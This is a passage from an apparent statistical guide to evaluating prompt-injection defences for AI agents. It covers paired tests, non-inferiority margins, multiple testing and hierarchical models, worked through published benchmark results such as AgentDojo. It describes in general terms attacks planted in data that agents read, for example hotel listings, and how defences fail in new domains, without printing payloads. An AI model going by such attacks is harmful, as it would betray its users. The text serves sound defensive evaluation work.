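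The written claim already counts each request once, so repeated attempts can't inflate the sample. However, the 72 requests it needs could still depend on one another if they share goals. If the team reuses nine attacker goals, each goal appears eight times. With a ρ of 0.1 between requests that share a goal, the design effect is 1.7, and the 72 requests are equivalent to about 42 independent ones. Even if every attack fails, the upper limit is then about 8%, and the result is inconclusive. With the same nine goals, the team would need 324 requests to match 72 independent ones. Writing a different goal for each of the 72 would take much less work. Anything else the requests share can also make them dependent, such as a hotel listing that carries the planted text or a template that one writer used for several requests.

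## Testing a defence's effect and its loss of effect in new domains

The team needs one test for whether the filter makes a difference in travel and another for whether it makes less difference there than in banking. An interval for one domain doesn't show either. For the first test, the team can run the same travel tasks with the filter off and on, so each task acts as its own control. For the second, the team has to compare the filter's effect on banking tasks with its effect on a different set of tasks in travel.

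Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The tests below assume independent tasks with one outcome per condition, so a team whose tasks share goals or documents has to account for clustering.

### The same tasks with the filter off and on

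Suppose attacks succeed on 12 of 15 travel tasks with the filter off and on 6 with it on, and those 6 are all among the 12. The exact McNemar test works as follows:

1. Sort the tasks by outcome. The attack succeeded both times on 6 tasks, only with the filter off on 6, only with the filter on on none, and neither time on 3.
2. Set aside the 9 tasks with the same outcome both times, because they don't favour either condition.
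3. Treat each remaining task as a coin toss. If the filter makes no difference, a task is equally likely to have changed in either direction.
4. Calculate the probability of a split at least this uneven. Six heads in six tosses has a probability of 1/64, and doubling it to include six tails gives p = 0.031.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, runs this test with the SciPy command `binomtest(b, b + c, 0.5)`, where b and c count the items that changed in each direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight wrong answers and breaks one right answer, giving p = 0.039.

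| Attacks that work only with the filter on | Attacks the filter must stop for p < 0.05 | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 |

When five tasks change, all in the same direction, the exact test gives p = 0.063, so at least six must change to reach p < 0.05. The common large-sample version gives p = 0.025 for the same five changes, which is why small samples need the exact version.

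The filter can only help against attacks that succeed without it, so a domain with fewer than six such attacks can't show a significant benefit, however good the filter is. The filter's written claim requires a baseline attack success rate of at least 30%, but 30% of 15 tasks is only four or five successes, which is fewer than the six needed.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a significant effect when there is one. If 30% of attacks succeed without a filter, and the filter stops 80% of those and never makes a failed attack succeed, the power is about 13% with 15 tasks, 76% with 30 and 94% with 40.

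A paired test can detect an effect even when the separate intervals overlap. In the example above, the Wilson intervals are 55% to 93% with the filter off and 20% to 64% with it on. These overlap, and an unpaired test gives p = 0.06. For this reason, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against judging paired comparisons by whether their separate intervals overlap. Its own intervals extend 15 to 25 points either side of each score.

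Some tasks will change outcome between runs even when the system hasn't changed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran the same test twice on Claude Opus 5. The model rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. This noise doesn't bias McNemar's test, because it is equally likely to go either way, but it makes a real effect harder to detect. A team can reduce the noise by making several attempts per task and averaging the results with and without the defence. It then takes the difference between the two averages for each task, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the flipped differences give an effect at least as large as the observed one.

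### Fifteen tests of EvoSafeHarness

In EvoSafeHarness, Li and colleagues applied McNemar's test to results from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark. They built a separate harness for each of the 15 combinations of five models and three domains (file systems, finance and telecoms), and ran 70 attack tasks per combination both with and without the harness. In half the tasks the user asks for something harmful, and in the other half the attack is hidden in data the agent reads.

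The harness significantly reduced attack success in 13 of the 15 combinations. These five include both exceptions:

| Model and domain | Successes in 70, harness off | Successes in 70, harness on | Attacks stopped / newly successful | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, telecoms | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 2 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 1.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6, file system | 7 | 0 | 7 / 0 | 0.016 |
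| GLM-5, finance | 15 | 7 | 10 / 2 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, file system | 55 | 31 | 26 / 2 | 0.000003 |

Sonnet 4.6 resisted almost every attack in telecoms and finance without a harness, so no harness could have shown a significant benefit there. The DeepSeek result has a far smaller p-value than the others in the table. This is strong evidence that the harness helps, but not that it helps enough, since 44% of attacks still succeeded.

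All 15 tests used new tasks from domains where the researchers had built the harness, so they provide no evidence about new domains. For the transfer to AgentDyn, Li and colleagues report percentages without a significance test. With one of the three models they used there, only 1.7% of attacks succeeded without a defence. At that rate, getting six successful attacks without a defence would take about 350 cases.

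The p-values also apply only to the harnesses tested because, as Li and colleagues point out, they don't account for randomness in the search that produces a harness. In a separate experiment, four models each wrote harnesses for the same target model, and the average ASR ranged from 5.2% to 17.6%. Another team running the same method could therefore get a noticeably better or worse defence.

### Different tasks in two domains

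Now suppose the filter is on in both domains, and attacks succeed on 0 of 15 banking tasks and 3 of 15 travel tasks. The banking tasks aren't paired with the travel tasks, so the team can't use McNemar's test.

Fisher's exact test holds the total at three successes and calculates how often chance would distribute them this unevenly. If the domain made no difference, all three would be in travel with probability 15/30 × 14/29 × 13/28, or 0.11. Doubling this to include the opposite result gives p = 0.22.

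Newcombe's method gives an interval for the size of the gap by combining the two Wilson intervals. These are 0% to 20.4% for banking and 7.1% to 45.2% for travel, and the measured gap is 20 points:

- lower end = 20 − √((20 − 7.1)² + (20.4 − 0)²) = −4 points
- upper end = 20 + √((45.2 − 20)² + (0 − 0)²) = 45 points

Under each square root, the first term is the distance from travel's ASR to one end of its interval, and the second is the corresponding distance for banking. The data are compatible with anything from slightly better protection in travel than in banking to protection 45 points worse. A paired version of this method can give an interval for the filter's effect in a single domain.

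With p = 0.22, the team might report "no significant gap between domains". This is accurate, but a customer could easily think it means the filter protects both domains equally well. If no attacks succeed in banking, the gap is significant under Fisher's test only if at least 5 of 15 succeed in travel. A filter that stops every attack in banking and lets through a fifth in travel would show a significant gap only 16% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 40 tasks in each domain. Detecting a smaller gap, between success rates of 5% and 10%, would take about 430 in each.

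The same mistake is easy to make with utility. Li and colleagues note that the utility intervals with and without the harness overlapped in all 15 combinations, and describe the modest loss of utility in each as within sampling noise. But each combination had only 30 harmless tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus on file systems, the agent completed 26 of 30 without the harness and 21 with it. Newcombe's interval for this loss, ignoring the pairing, is −4 to 36 percentage points, so the harness could be preventing the agent from completing a third of its legitimate tasks.

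### Showing that protection is nearly as good

To claim that the filter protects travel nearly as well as banking, the team needs a non-inferiority test. Before the test, it chooses a margin, the largest loss of protection it would accept. It makes the claim only if the whole interval for the loss is below that margin. If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive.

With a margin of 10 points, 0 successes in 15 tasks in one domain and 3 in 15 in the other is an inconclusive result, because the interval for the difference extends to 45 points. Zero successes in both domains would also be inconclusive, because the interval would extend to 20 points. If there were still no successes, the team would need 35 tasks in each domain to get the upper end below 10 points.

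A real filter will let some attacks through, so the team should plan for more tasks. If the true ASR is p in both domains, the number of tasks needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is for a 95% interval and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing when the domains really are equal.

| True ASR in both domains | Tasks per domain, 10-point margin | Tasks per domain, 5-point margin |
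|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 299 |
| 10% | 142 | 566 |
| 20% | 252 | 1,005 |

A test with a wide margin requires fewer tasks but may make the claim worthless. With a 10-point margin, a filter could pass with an attack success rate of 2% in banking and 11% in travel. The margin should depend on how much harm the extra successful attacks would do.

Weak attacks in travel also make non-inferiority easier to show, so the test should count only if travel meets the minimum baseline.

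Li and colleagues use a margin for a different purpose, to decide when to drop a candidate early in their search for a harness. They do so only if they are confident that its score (utility minus ASR) is more than 10 points below the score for no defence. This is a sensible way to avoid discarding good candidates on little data, but keeping a candidate isn't evidence that its score is within 10 points of the score for no defence. A non-inferiority test would require that evidence.

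### An interval for the loss of effect

So far, the comparison between domains has used only the ASRs with the filter on. To compare the filter's effect in each domain, the team needs all four ASRs. Suppose it tests 20 tasks in each domain with the filter off and on:

| Domain | Succeeded both times | Only with filter off | Only with filter on | Neither time | ASR, off → on | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
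| Banking | 1 | 11 | 0 | 8 | 60% → 5% | 0.001 |
| Travel | 3 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 40% → 15% | 0.06 |

The filter has a significant effect in banking but not in travel. Comparing its effects in the two domains requires the difference of differences, which is the 55-point reduction in banking minus the 25-point reduction in travel, or 30 points. The two separate tests don't make this comparison, so they don't show that the filter works in banking and not in travel.

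The team can get an interval for this difference by resampling tasks. It draws 20 banking tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each task's two outcomes together. It does the same for travel, calculates the reduction in each domain and subtracts the travel reduction from the banking reduction. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results runs from about 0 to 60 points. This is weak evidence that the filter prevents fewer attacks in travel, and the interval is too wide to estimate precisely how many fewer.

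As with a single ASR, resampling gives an interval with no width if every attack fails. Posterior simulation avoids this by treating the true shares of the four outcomes as unknown. The team starts with a prior, updates it with the counts, draws thousands of plausible sets of shares for each domain, and calculates the difference of differences for each draw. With only 20 tasks, the choice of prior affects the result. A uniform prior, which adds one task to each outcome's count, gives an interval of about −5 to 55 points, while a weaker prior that adds a quarter of a task to each count gives about 0 to 57.

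Travel's lower baseline accounts for some of the 30 points, so the team should also compare the relative reductions. Of the attacks that succeeded without the filter, it stopped 11 of 12 in banking and 5 of 8 in travel, a gap of 29 points. Newcombe's interval for this gap runs from about −7 to 62 points. Only 20 of the test's 40 tasks contribute to this comparison, because the attacks on the other 20 failed even without the filter.

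### What seven fewer successes show about SecOPD

Peng and colleagues reported that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded on 26.7% of pairs without defensive training, 5.5% with Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defence, and 4.7% with SecOPD. Both methods therefore clearly reduced attack success in the new domain.

The claim that SecOPD does better than Meta-SecAlign there rests on a difference of seven successes. Both models faced the same 949 pairs, so McNemar's test is the right one. It requires the number of pairs on which only one model failed, which Peng and colleagues don't report, but their totals for each suite limit the possibilities:

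| Suite | Pairs | Successes, no defensive training | Meta-SecAlign | SecOPD | Possible p for the two defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 57 | 19 | 7 | 0.0005 to 0.03 |
| Slack | 105 | 71 | 33 | 26 | 0.02 to 0.4 |
| Travel | 140 | 59 | 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| Workspace | 560 | 66 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| All | 949 | 253 | 52 | 45 | 0.28 to 0.54 |

For the full benchmark, p is at least 0.28, so the difference of seven isn't evidence that either defence is better overall. Within individual suites, SecOPD did better in banking and worse in travel, and both differences are significant if the pairs are independent. But travel has only 20 user tasks and 7 attacker goals, so all nine successes there could come from one or two weaknesses.

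The model could also handle up to 32,768 tokens (word fragments) at once in the SecOPD run, twice the limit in the Meta-SecAlign run. This could explain some of the difference between their results.

Settling the overall comparison would take a much larger benchmark. For 80% power, the number of pairs needed is roughly 7.85 times the share of pairs on which the defences differ, divided by the square of the difference in ASR. The two defences must differ on at least 31 of the 949 pairs, so the benchmark would need at least 4,700 pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates such sample sizes for published model comparisons. In an extreme case, two models disagreed on 241 questions but their totals differed by only one, so separating them would take about 2.4 million questions.

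SecOPD has a much larger advantage on text tasks, where attacks optimised against each model succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The AgentDojo test used a fixed attack, so it can't show whether this advantage holds on tool-use tasks. Running the optimised attack on AgentDojo would be more informative than adding thousands of pairs with the fixed attack.

### Testing many domains or many defences

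If a useless filter has a 5% chance of a significant result in each domain, the chance of at least one significant result is 19% across four independent domains and 40% across ten. A team that tests ten domains and reports only the one where the filter seemed to work will often be reporting a chance result.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The team sorts its p-values from smallest to largest. With 15 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. In Li and colleagues' results, 11 of the 13 significant combinations pass. The twelfth has a p-value of 0.016, above its limit of 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

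Two of the 15 tests could never have been significant, because fewer than six tasks changed outcome in both directions combined. The team can leave these tests out of the count, since they can't produce a false positive. For the remaining 13, the last two significance limits are 0.025 and 0.05, and all 13 results pass. The count of changed tasks includes both directions because choosing domains by the number of attacks stopped would favour the defence.

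Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. A team that says its filter works in all four named domains needs a significant result in each, so it doesn't need a correction. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a filter that works in all four domains would pass all four tests only 41% of the time. A team that wants to list whichever domains showed a benefit does need a correction. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applies Holm's method both to all 40 of its tests and to the 28 planned in writing beforehand, so readers can see which results depend on the choice of tests.

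Looking for the worst domain causes a similar problem. If the true ASR is 5% in each of ten domains and the team tests 20 tasks in each, the highest measured ASR will be 15% or more over half the time. The team should still investigate a bad result, because missing a real weakness could cause harm, but it needs to run fresh tasks from that domain to confirm the result.

Trying many versions of a defence raises the same issue. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) searched for better versions of a safety instruction, the text that tells a model to refuse harmful requests. Some versions were readable text, while "soft" ones replaced the words with numbers that the model processes directly. They tested 97 promising candidates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests not used in the search. The original instruction had an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.0% on AdvBench.

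| Type of candidate | Tested | Lower ASR than the original | Significantly lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Original text plus a soft ending | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Original text plus unrestricted word fragments | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Original text plus a more readable ending | 65 | 42 | 1 |

All 11 soft candidates improved, by a median of 4.1 points. If they were independent, the chance of all 11 changing in the same direction would be about one in a thousand. But they came from the same kind of search, answered the same requests and shared one baseline. If the baseline happened to be high, all 11 would look better.

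The individual tests are also weak evidence. Even if no candidate were really better, about 2.5% of the 95% intervals, or 2.4 of the 97, would show a significant reduction by chance. Dherin and colleagues found three, without correcting for multiple tests. However, they ran each candidate only five times, so they could easily have missed real improvements. Their intervals also cover only variation between runs on fixed requests, so even the significant results don't account for the choice of harmful requests in AdvBench. The soft method may well transfer, but the results give little reason to trust any particular candidate.

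In another of their experiments, results on the prompts used for selection were a poor guide to results on new prompts. They started from a longer instruction and picked 18 candidates that hadn't raised ASR on the selection prompts and had reduced unnecessary refusals. On new prompts, 15 of the 18 had a higher ASR than the original instruction, and for nine of those the increase was significant.

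## Combining domains and predicting the next one

When the team tests several domains, it gets an ASR for each, but most readers will want one number. The team can average the ASRs in more than one way, and it may also want to predict the ASR in an untested domain.

### Which average to report

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, present a small model that deletes any instruction addressed to an AI from tool outputs before the agent reads them. They report results for each AgentDojo suite:

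| Suite | Pairs | Claude Sonnet 3.7, no defence | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, CommandSans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 560 | 2.68% | 22.50% | 1.79% |
| Travel | 140 | 0.71% | 11.43% | 22.14% |
| Banking | 144 | 4.17% | 62.50% | 0.69% |
| Slack | 105 | 23.81% | 92.38% | 12.38% |
| All pairs pooled | 949 | 4.95% | 34.67% | 5.80% |
| Mean of the four suites | | 7.8% | 47.2% | 9.3% |

The paper gives AgentDojo's older total of 629 cases, but its percentages fit only the newer version with 949.

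Because most pairs come from the workspace suite, the undefended Claude model has a pooled attack success rate of only 4.95%, even though nearly a quarter of attacks succeed in the Slack suite. Giving each suite equal weight raises the average to 7.8%.

The pooled ASR estimates how often attacks succeed on pairs drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Each suite's share of those pairs depends on how many tasks and goals the designers wrote for it, which has little to do with how anyone uses an agent. The equal-weight mean estimates the ASR in a suite picked at random, so it suits a claim that treats the domains as examples of a wider population. Customers who know how they will use the agent can choose their own weights. If 70% of the work is team chat and each of the other three applications accounts for 10%, Claude's weighted average ASR is 17.4%.

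The choice of weights also affects precision. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives the variance of a weighted average of independent results as the sum of each domain's variance times the square of its weight. If Claude's pairs are independent, the standard error is 0.7 points for the pooled ASR and 1.1 points for the equal-weight mean. Slack contributes 82% of the variance of the equal-weight mean, so adding Slack tasks would improve that mean's precision most.

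Any average can hide a domain where the defence does harm. With GPT-4o, CommandSans cut the pooled ASR from 34.67% to 5.80%, but in travel the ASR nearly doubled, from 16 successes in 140 to 31. The share of travel tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64% to 39%, while the pooled share rose from 47% to 63%. The increase in travel ASR is statistically significant if the pairs are independent, but each travel goal appears in 20 pairs, so a single goal could account for all 15 extra successes. A second version of CommandSans, trained on additional synthetic data, cut the pooled ASR to 3.48% but left the travel ASR unchanged at 11.43%.

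The team should report the worst domain's ASR alongside the average if attackers can choose where to attack, since they will prefer the weakest application, or if success in one domain can't make up for failure in another. For example, a secure calendar assistant doesn't make an insecure records assistant acceptable to a hospital. The highest measured ASR tends to overstate that domain's true ASR, as explained earlier, so the team should measure that domain again on new tasks.

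### Why two reasonable intervals disagree

Suppose the team tests its filter in four held-out domains, with 15 independent tasks in each. No attacks succeed in travel or chat, one succeeds in email and six succeed in shopping. The domains are the same size, so the pooled ASR and the equal-weight mean are both 11.7%.

If the team pools the results, it has 7 successes in 60 tasks, with a Wilson interval of 5.8% to 22.2%. If it instead treats the four ASRs (0%, 6.7%, 0% and 40%) as four observations, the t-interval is −19% to 42%. An ASR can't be negative, so the lower end shows how badly a bell curve fits these results.

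The two methods differ in whether they allow for variation between domains. For domains of equal size, the average varies as follows:

variance of the average = between-domain variance ÷ number of domains + within-domain variance ÷ total number of tasks

The between-domain variance measures how much the true ASRs differ. The within-domain variance measures how much outcomes differ between tasks in the same domain. The team can estimate both:

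1. For each domain, multiply the ASR by one minus the ASR. The results are 0, 0.062, 0 and 0.24, and their average is 0.076. Multiplying by 15/14, the usual correction for small samples, gives a within-domain variance of 0.081.
2. Calculate the variance of the four measured ASRs, which is 0.037.
3. Subtract the part due to testing only 15 tasks per domain, which is 0.081 ÷ 15, or 0.005. This leaves a between-domain variance of about 0.031. Its square root is 18 points, the estimated standard deviation of the true ASRs.

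The variance of the average is then 0.031 ÷ 4 + 0.081 ÷ 60, or 0.0092, which gives a standard error of 9.6 points. About 85% of that variance comes from differences between domains. The pooled interval leaves out these differences, so its standard error is only about 4 points.

The pooled interval is roughly right if the claim covers only these four domains, because the between-domain term doesn't apply to fixed domains. It is much too narrow for a claim about other domains, because it assumes that all domains have about the same ASR. The results are strong evidence against that assumption. If it were true, the chance of at least six of the seven successes falling in one domain would be about one in 400.

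### When more tasks stop helping

Adding tasks reduces only the second term of the formula. With the variances estimated above, different designs would give these standard errors:

| Domains | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 60 | 9.6 points |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | 8.9 points |
| 4 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.8 points |
| 8 | 15 | 120 | 6.8 points |
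| 12 | 5 | 60 | 6.3 points |

Ten times as many tasks in the same four domains would hardly reduce the standard error, but spreading the original 60 tasks over 12 domains would cut it by a third.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same pattern in published tests of agents' abilities. They analysed 29,923 runs from a leaderboard covering nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its answers into actions). They measured reliability, the share of the variation in models' scores that comes from lasting differences between models rather than from the particular tasks, scaffolds or benchmarks. With a reliability of 1, the models' ranking would stay the same in a new test of the same kind.

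They estimated that adding an infinite number of similar tasks to any of the nine benchmarks would raise its reliability by at most about 0.10. The reliability of Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and some models did better with one than with another. Adding tasks can't show how a model would do with a scaffold nobody has tried.

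Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helped much more. For the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. Hardy and colleagues also estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough for a reliability of 0.71. This would cost about $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

These figures are for ranking models by capability, so they can't be applied directly to an ASR. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model doesn't affect a ranking, because it lowers all the scores together. But a claim that a filter lets through fewer than 5% of attacks depends on the ASR itself. If shopping assistants are easier to attack than other assistants, including one raises the ASR. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were much less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so differences between domains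 may matter even more for a claim about an ASR than for a ranking.

Their comparison also assumes that adding a benchmark costs nothing beyond running its tasks. A team that has to build each domain needs to include that cost. The number of tasks per domain that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is:

√(cost of a new domain, in tasks × within-domain variance ÷ between-domain variance)

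If setting up a domain takes as much work as writing 20 tasks, as in the earlier budget example, the best number of tasks per domain is √(20 × 0.081 ÷ 0.031), or about 7. The earlier budget of 300 tasks would then cover 11 domains with 7 tasks each, with a standard error of about 6 points. Three domains with 80 tasks each would use the same budget but give a standard error of about 10 points. The formula requires the between-domain variance, and four domains give only a rough estimate of it. The team can start with a small pilot, then recalculate as it adds domains.

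### A model of how domains differ

To predict the ASR in a new domain, such as a customer's own application, the team needs to model the whole distribution of true ASRs across domains, not just their average. If true ASRs have a standard deviation of 18 points, a new domain's ASR could be far from the average even if the team knew the average exactly.

A hierarchical model estimates each domain's ASR and the spread between domains together. The beta-binomial model used earlier for tasks within a domain also works for domains within a population, with domains replacing tasks and tasks replacing trials. Longjohn and colleagues describe this model for benchmarks that combine several tasks. They give the beta distribution two unknown parameters, here called a and b. The average ASR over all domains is a ÷ (a + b), and a larger a + b means the domains are more alike.

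As before, the team draws many pairs of a and b from a prior and weights each pair by how well it predicts the results, here 0, 1, 0 and 6 successes. To predict the ASR in a fifth domain, the team draws one of these pairs at random according to the weights, then draws an ASR from the beta distribution with that a and b. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the ASRs.

The model also changes the estimates for the four tested domains. If a and b were known, the estimate for each domain would be:

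(successes + a) ÷ (tasks + a + b)

This moves each ASR from its measured value towards the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. How far it moves depends on a + b. With an overall average of 11.7%, the estimates are:

| Domain | Measured ASR | a + b = 2.3 | a + b = 20 | a + b = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Email | 6.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
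| Chat | 0% | 1.5% | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Shopping | 40% | 36.2% | 23.8% | 11.7% |

The value of 2.3 matches the between-domain variance estimated above. At 20,000, the model treats all domains as practically identical.

Shrinkage usually makes a set of estimates more accurate as a whole, because extreme results in small samples are often partly luck. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) reports that analysing several datasets together reduced estimation error compared with averaging the results for each dataset separately. For safety, however, shrinkage can understate the risk in a domain where the defence works poorly. If shopping really is different, perhaps because sellers write most of the text the agent reads, the model would lower its ASR estimate from 40% to 24% only because the filter worked in other domains.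 The team should therefore publish the raw counts next to the estimates.

### Predicting the fifth domain under different priors

Longjohn and colleagues gave a and b each an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000, intending to allow a wide range of values. The table compares this prior with two that differ only in the mean. The second column gives the standard deviation of true ASRs that each prior implies before the test, when the average ASR is about 12%.

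| Prior mean of a and of b | Typical spread between domains before the test | Predicted ASR in a fifth domain | 95% interval for a fifth domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 points | 13% | 6% to 22% |
| 10 | 8 points | 13% | 0% to about 52% |
| 1 | 20 points | 19% | 0% to about 94% |

With the first prior, the prediction is almost the same as the pooled interval. A prior that puts a and b in the thousands implies that all domains have nearly the same ASR, though it may look uninformative. Sixty tasks are too few to outweigh this prior, even though six of the seven successes were in shopping. The same pattern would easily outweigh it with thousands of test items in each domain. Longjohn and colleagues use an example with tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions.

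With the second prior, attacks in a new domain could succeed almost never or about half the time. With the third, the data barely limit the fifth domain's ASR, although the predicted value is closer to 0% than to 100%.

A single beta distribution may fit poorly if a defence stops nearly everything in most domains and nearly nothing in a few. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, allow for this pattern by mixing up to four beta distributions. They note that the units in such a model don't have to be tasks, and they apply it to different prompts. A team could apply it to domains too, but it would need many of them. Even with 30 problems from a mathematics competition and five attempts at each, the paper's intervals for success over 60 attempts were 25 to 30 points wide.

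### Mixed models, meta-analysis and small-area estimation

Other fields have their own methods for combining related groups, but these methods rest on similar assumptions about how the groups differ, so the shortage of domains limits them too.

**Mixed models** usually work with the logarithm of the odds of success. For this test, a task's log odds would be the sum of an overall level, a domain effect and a task effect. The model assumes that each kind of effect follows a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals, provided that their assumptions were reasonable. They also gave some ways to check those assumptions and to find questions that might be faulty.

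That result is good evidence for using mixed models when there are many questions and many systems. It is much weaker evidence for using them with four domains, because the effects in the published example are for questions, and each benchmark has many questions. A mixed model of the filter's results would estimate the spread between domains from only four values. With so few domains, the usual fitting methods often estimate the spread as zero. If one, two, two and two attacks had succeeded in the four domains, the estimate would be zero, and the model would predict the same attack success rate for a fifth domain as for the other four.

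Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fit mixed models with Bayesian methods in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They say partial pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because a low score on one reasoning benchmark also informs the estimate for another. This helps when estimating the ASR in a domain with few tasks. But the model has to estimate from the domains how much one domain's results should affect another's estimate, and a small number of domains provides little information about that.

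Carmona, Jiang and Dong (2025) compare language models for biomedical text, using regression to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the dataset and of random variation in training. A team comparing two filters could do the same, so that a filter doesn't look worse because its tests included a harder domain.

**Random-effects meta-analysis** combines the results of separate studies, such as trials of a drug in different hospitals. Here each domain would be a study. The usual method weights each study by 1 ÷ (between-study variance + that study's own variance), so more precise studies count for more. The Hartung-Knapp version estimates the standard error from how much the studies' results vary, and uses a t-distribution to allow for the small number of studies. With four equally weighted domains, it gives the same t-interval as above, from −19% to 42%.

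The standard weights work poorly when few attacks succeed. No attacks succeeded in travel or chat, so the textbook variance for both is zero. They therefore look perfectly precise and get the most weight. Shopping, where the filter did worst, gets the least, which lowers the average from 11.7% to about 9%. Using the same within-domain variance for every domain avoids this problem.

Meta-analysts also calculate a prediction interval for the next study:

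average ± t × √(between-study variance + squared standard error of the average)

For the filter, the square root is 20 points. Some versions of the method use a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which puts the upper end at 76%, while others use two, which puts it at 98%. Both have a lower end far below zero. The method needs no explicit prior, but with four domains this small technical choice moves the upper end by more than 20 points.

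**Small-area estimation** comes from surveys that have many respondents in total but few in each district. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, adapt it to report an AI system's performance in each domain. They build on the Fay-Herriot model, which combines a domain's own result with a prediction based on all the domains. The domain's own result gets a weight of:

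between-domain variance ÷ (between-domain variance + sampling variance of that result)

For shopping, this is about 0.031 ÷ (0.031 + 0.005), or 85%, if the team uses the average sampling variance. The estimate is then about 36%, almost the same as the beta-binomial estimate with a matching spread.

The prediction can use facts about each domain, such as what share of requests are open-ended or how much of the text the agent reads comes from strangers. These facts could help predict results in a new domain more accurately than the overall average would. Kawano and colleagues also describe a version for domains arranged in groups, such as 34 types of task in five benchmarks, where the estimate for each domain draws most on other domains in its group. On data for which they knew every outcome, their estimates were more accurate than estimates from each domain alone, and their intervals contained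 the true value about as often as stated.

Their method estimates performance in known domains and relies on having many of them; one of their datasets had 63. They also warn that the model's assumptions matter most in the domains with the fewest results. The first assumption is that a domain's measured average roughly follows a bell curve, which fails for 0 successes in 15. If the team calculated travel's sampling variance from travel's own data, the variance would be zero and the formula would give travel's result a weight of 100%. The second assumption is that the prediction from other domains is good, which a team with four domains can hardly check.

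None of these methods fixes a biased choice of domains. Kawano and colleagues illustrate this with conversations that users had rated for satisfaction. When they sampled rejected responses about twice as often as others, the estimates were biased, and collecting more ratings only narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. Similarly, a team that mostly tests applications that are easy to defend will get a prediction that is too low, whichever model it uses.

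### A bound that needs no model of the spread

The team can make a weaker prediction without choosing a prior or a distribution. It only has to assume that the tested domains and the next one are exchangeable, which means that nothing known in advance makes any of them more likely than another to have a high ASR. Each of the five domains is then equally likely to be the worst. The chance that the fifth is worse than all four tested domains is therefore 1/5, or 20%. More generally, after D domains it is:

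1 ÷ (D + 1)

Ties can only make this chance smaller. To get it down to 5%, the team would need to test 19 domains.

The bound applies to true ASRs and also to measured ones, provided the team tests every domain the same way. Before any testing, there is at most a 20% chance that more attacks will succeed in the fifth domain's 15 tasks than in any of the first four. The 20% is an average over all the results the team might have seen, so it doesn't take into account that shopping had six successes, which is a high number to beat.

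By the same reasoning, if a customer plans to use the filter in several new domains, the chance that the worst domain overall is among them is the number of new domains divided by the total number of domains. With four tested domains and six new ones, it is 60%.

If the team drew its four domains at random, it can also put an upper limit on the share of domains that are worse than any it tested. If a share s of all domains has a true ASR above some level, the probability that none of the four comes from that share is (1 − s)^4, which is 5% when s is 53%. So the team can say with 95% confidence only that at most 53% of domains have a higher true ASR than the worst of the four. The calculation is the same as for the one-sided limit when all attacks fail, with domains in place of tasks.

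These limits would hold even if all 60 attacks had failed. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the pooled result would then have an upper end of 6.0%, but the chance that the fifth domain has the highest true ASR could still be as high as 20%, and the calculation doesn't limit how high that ASR might be.

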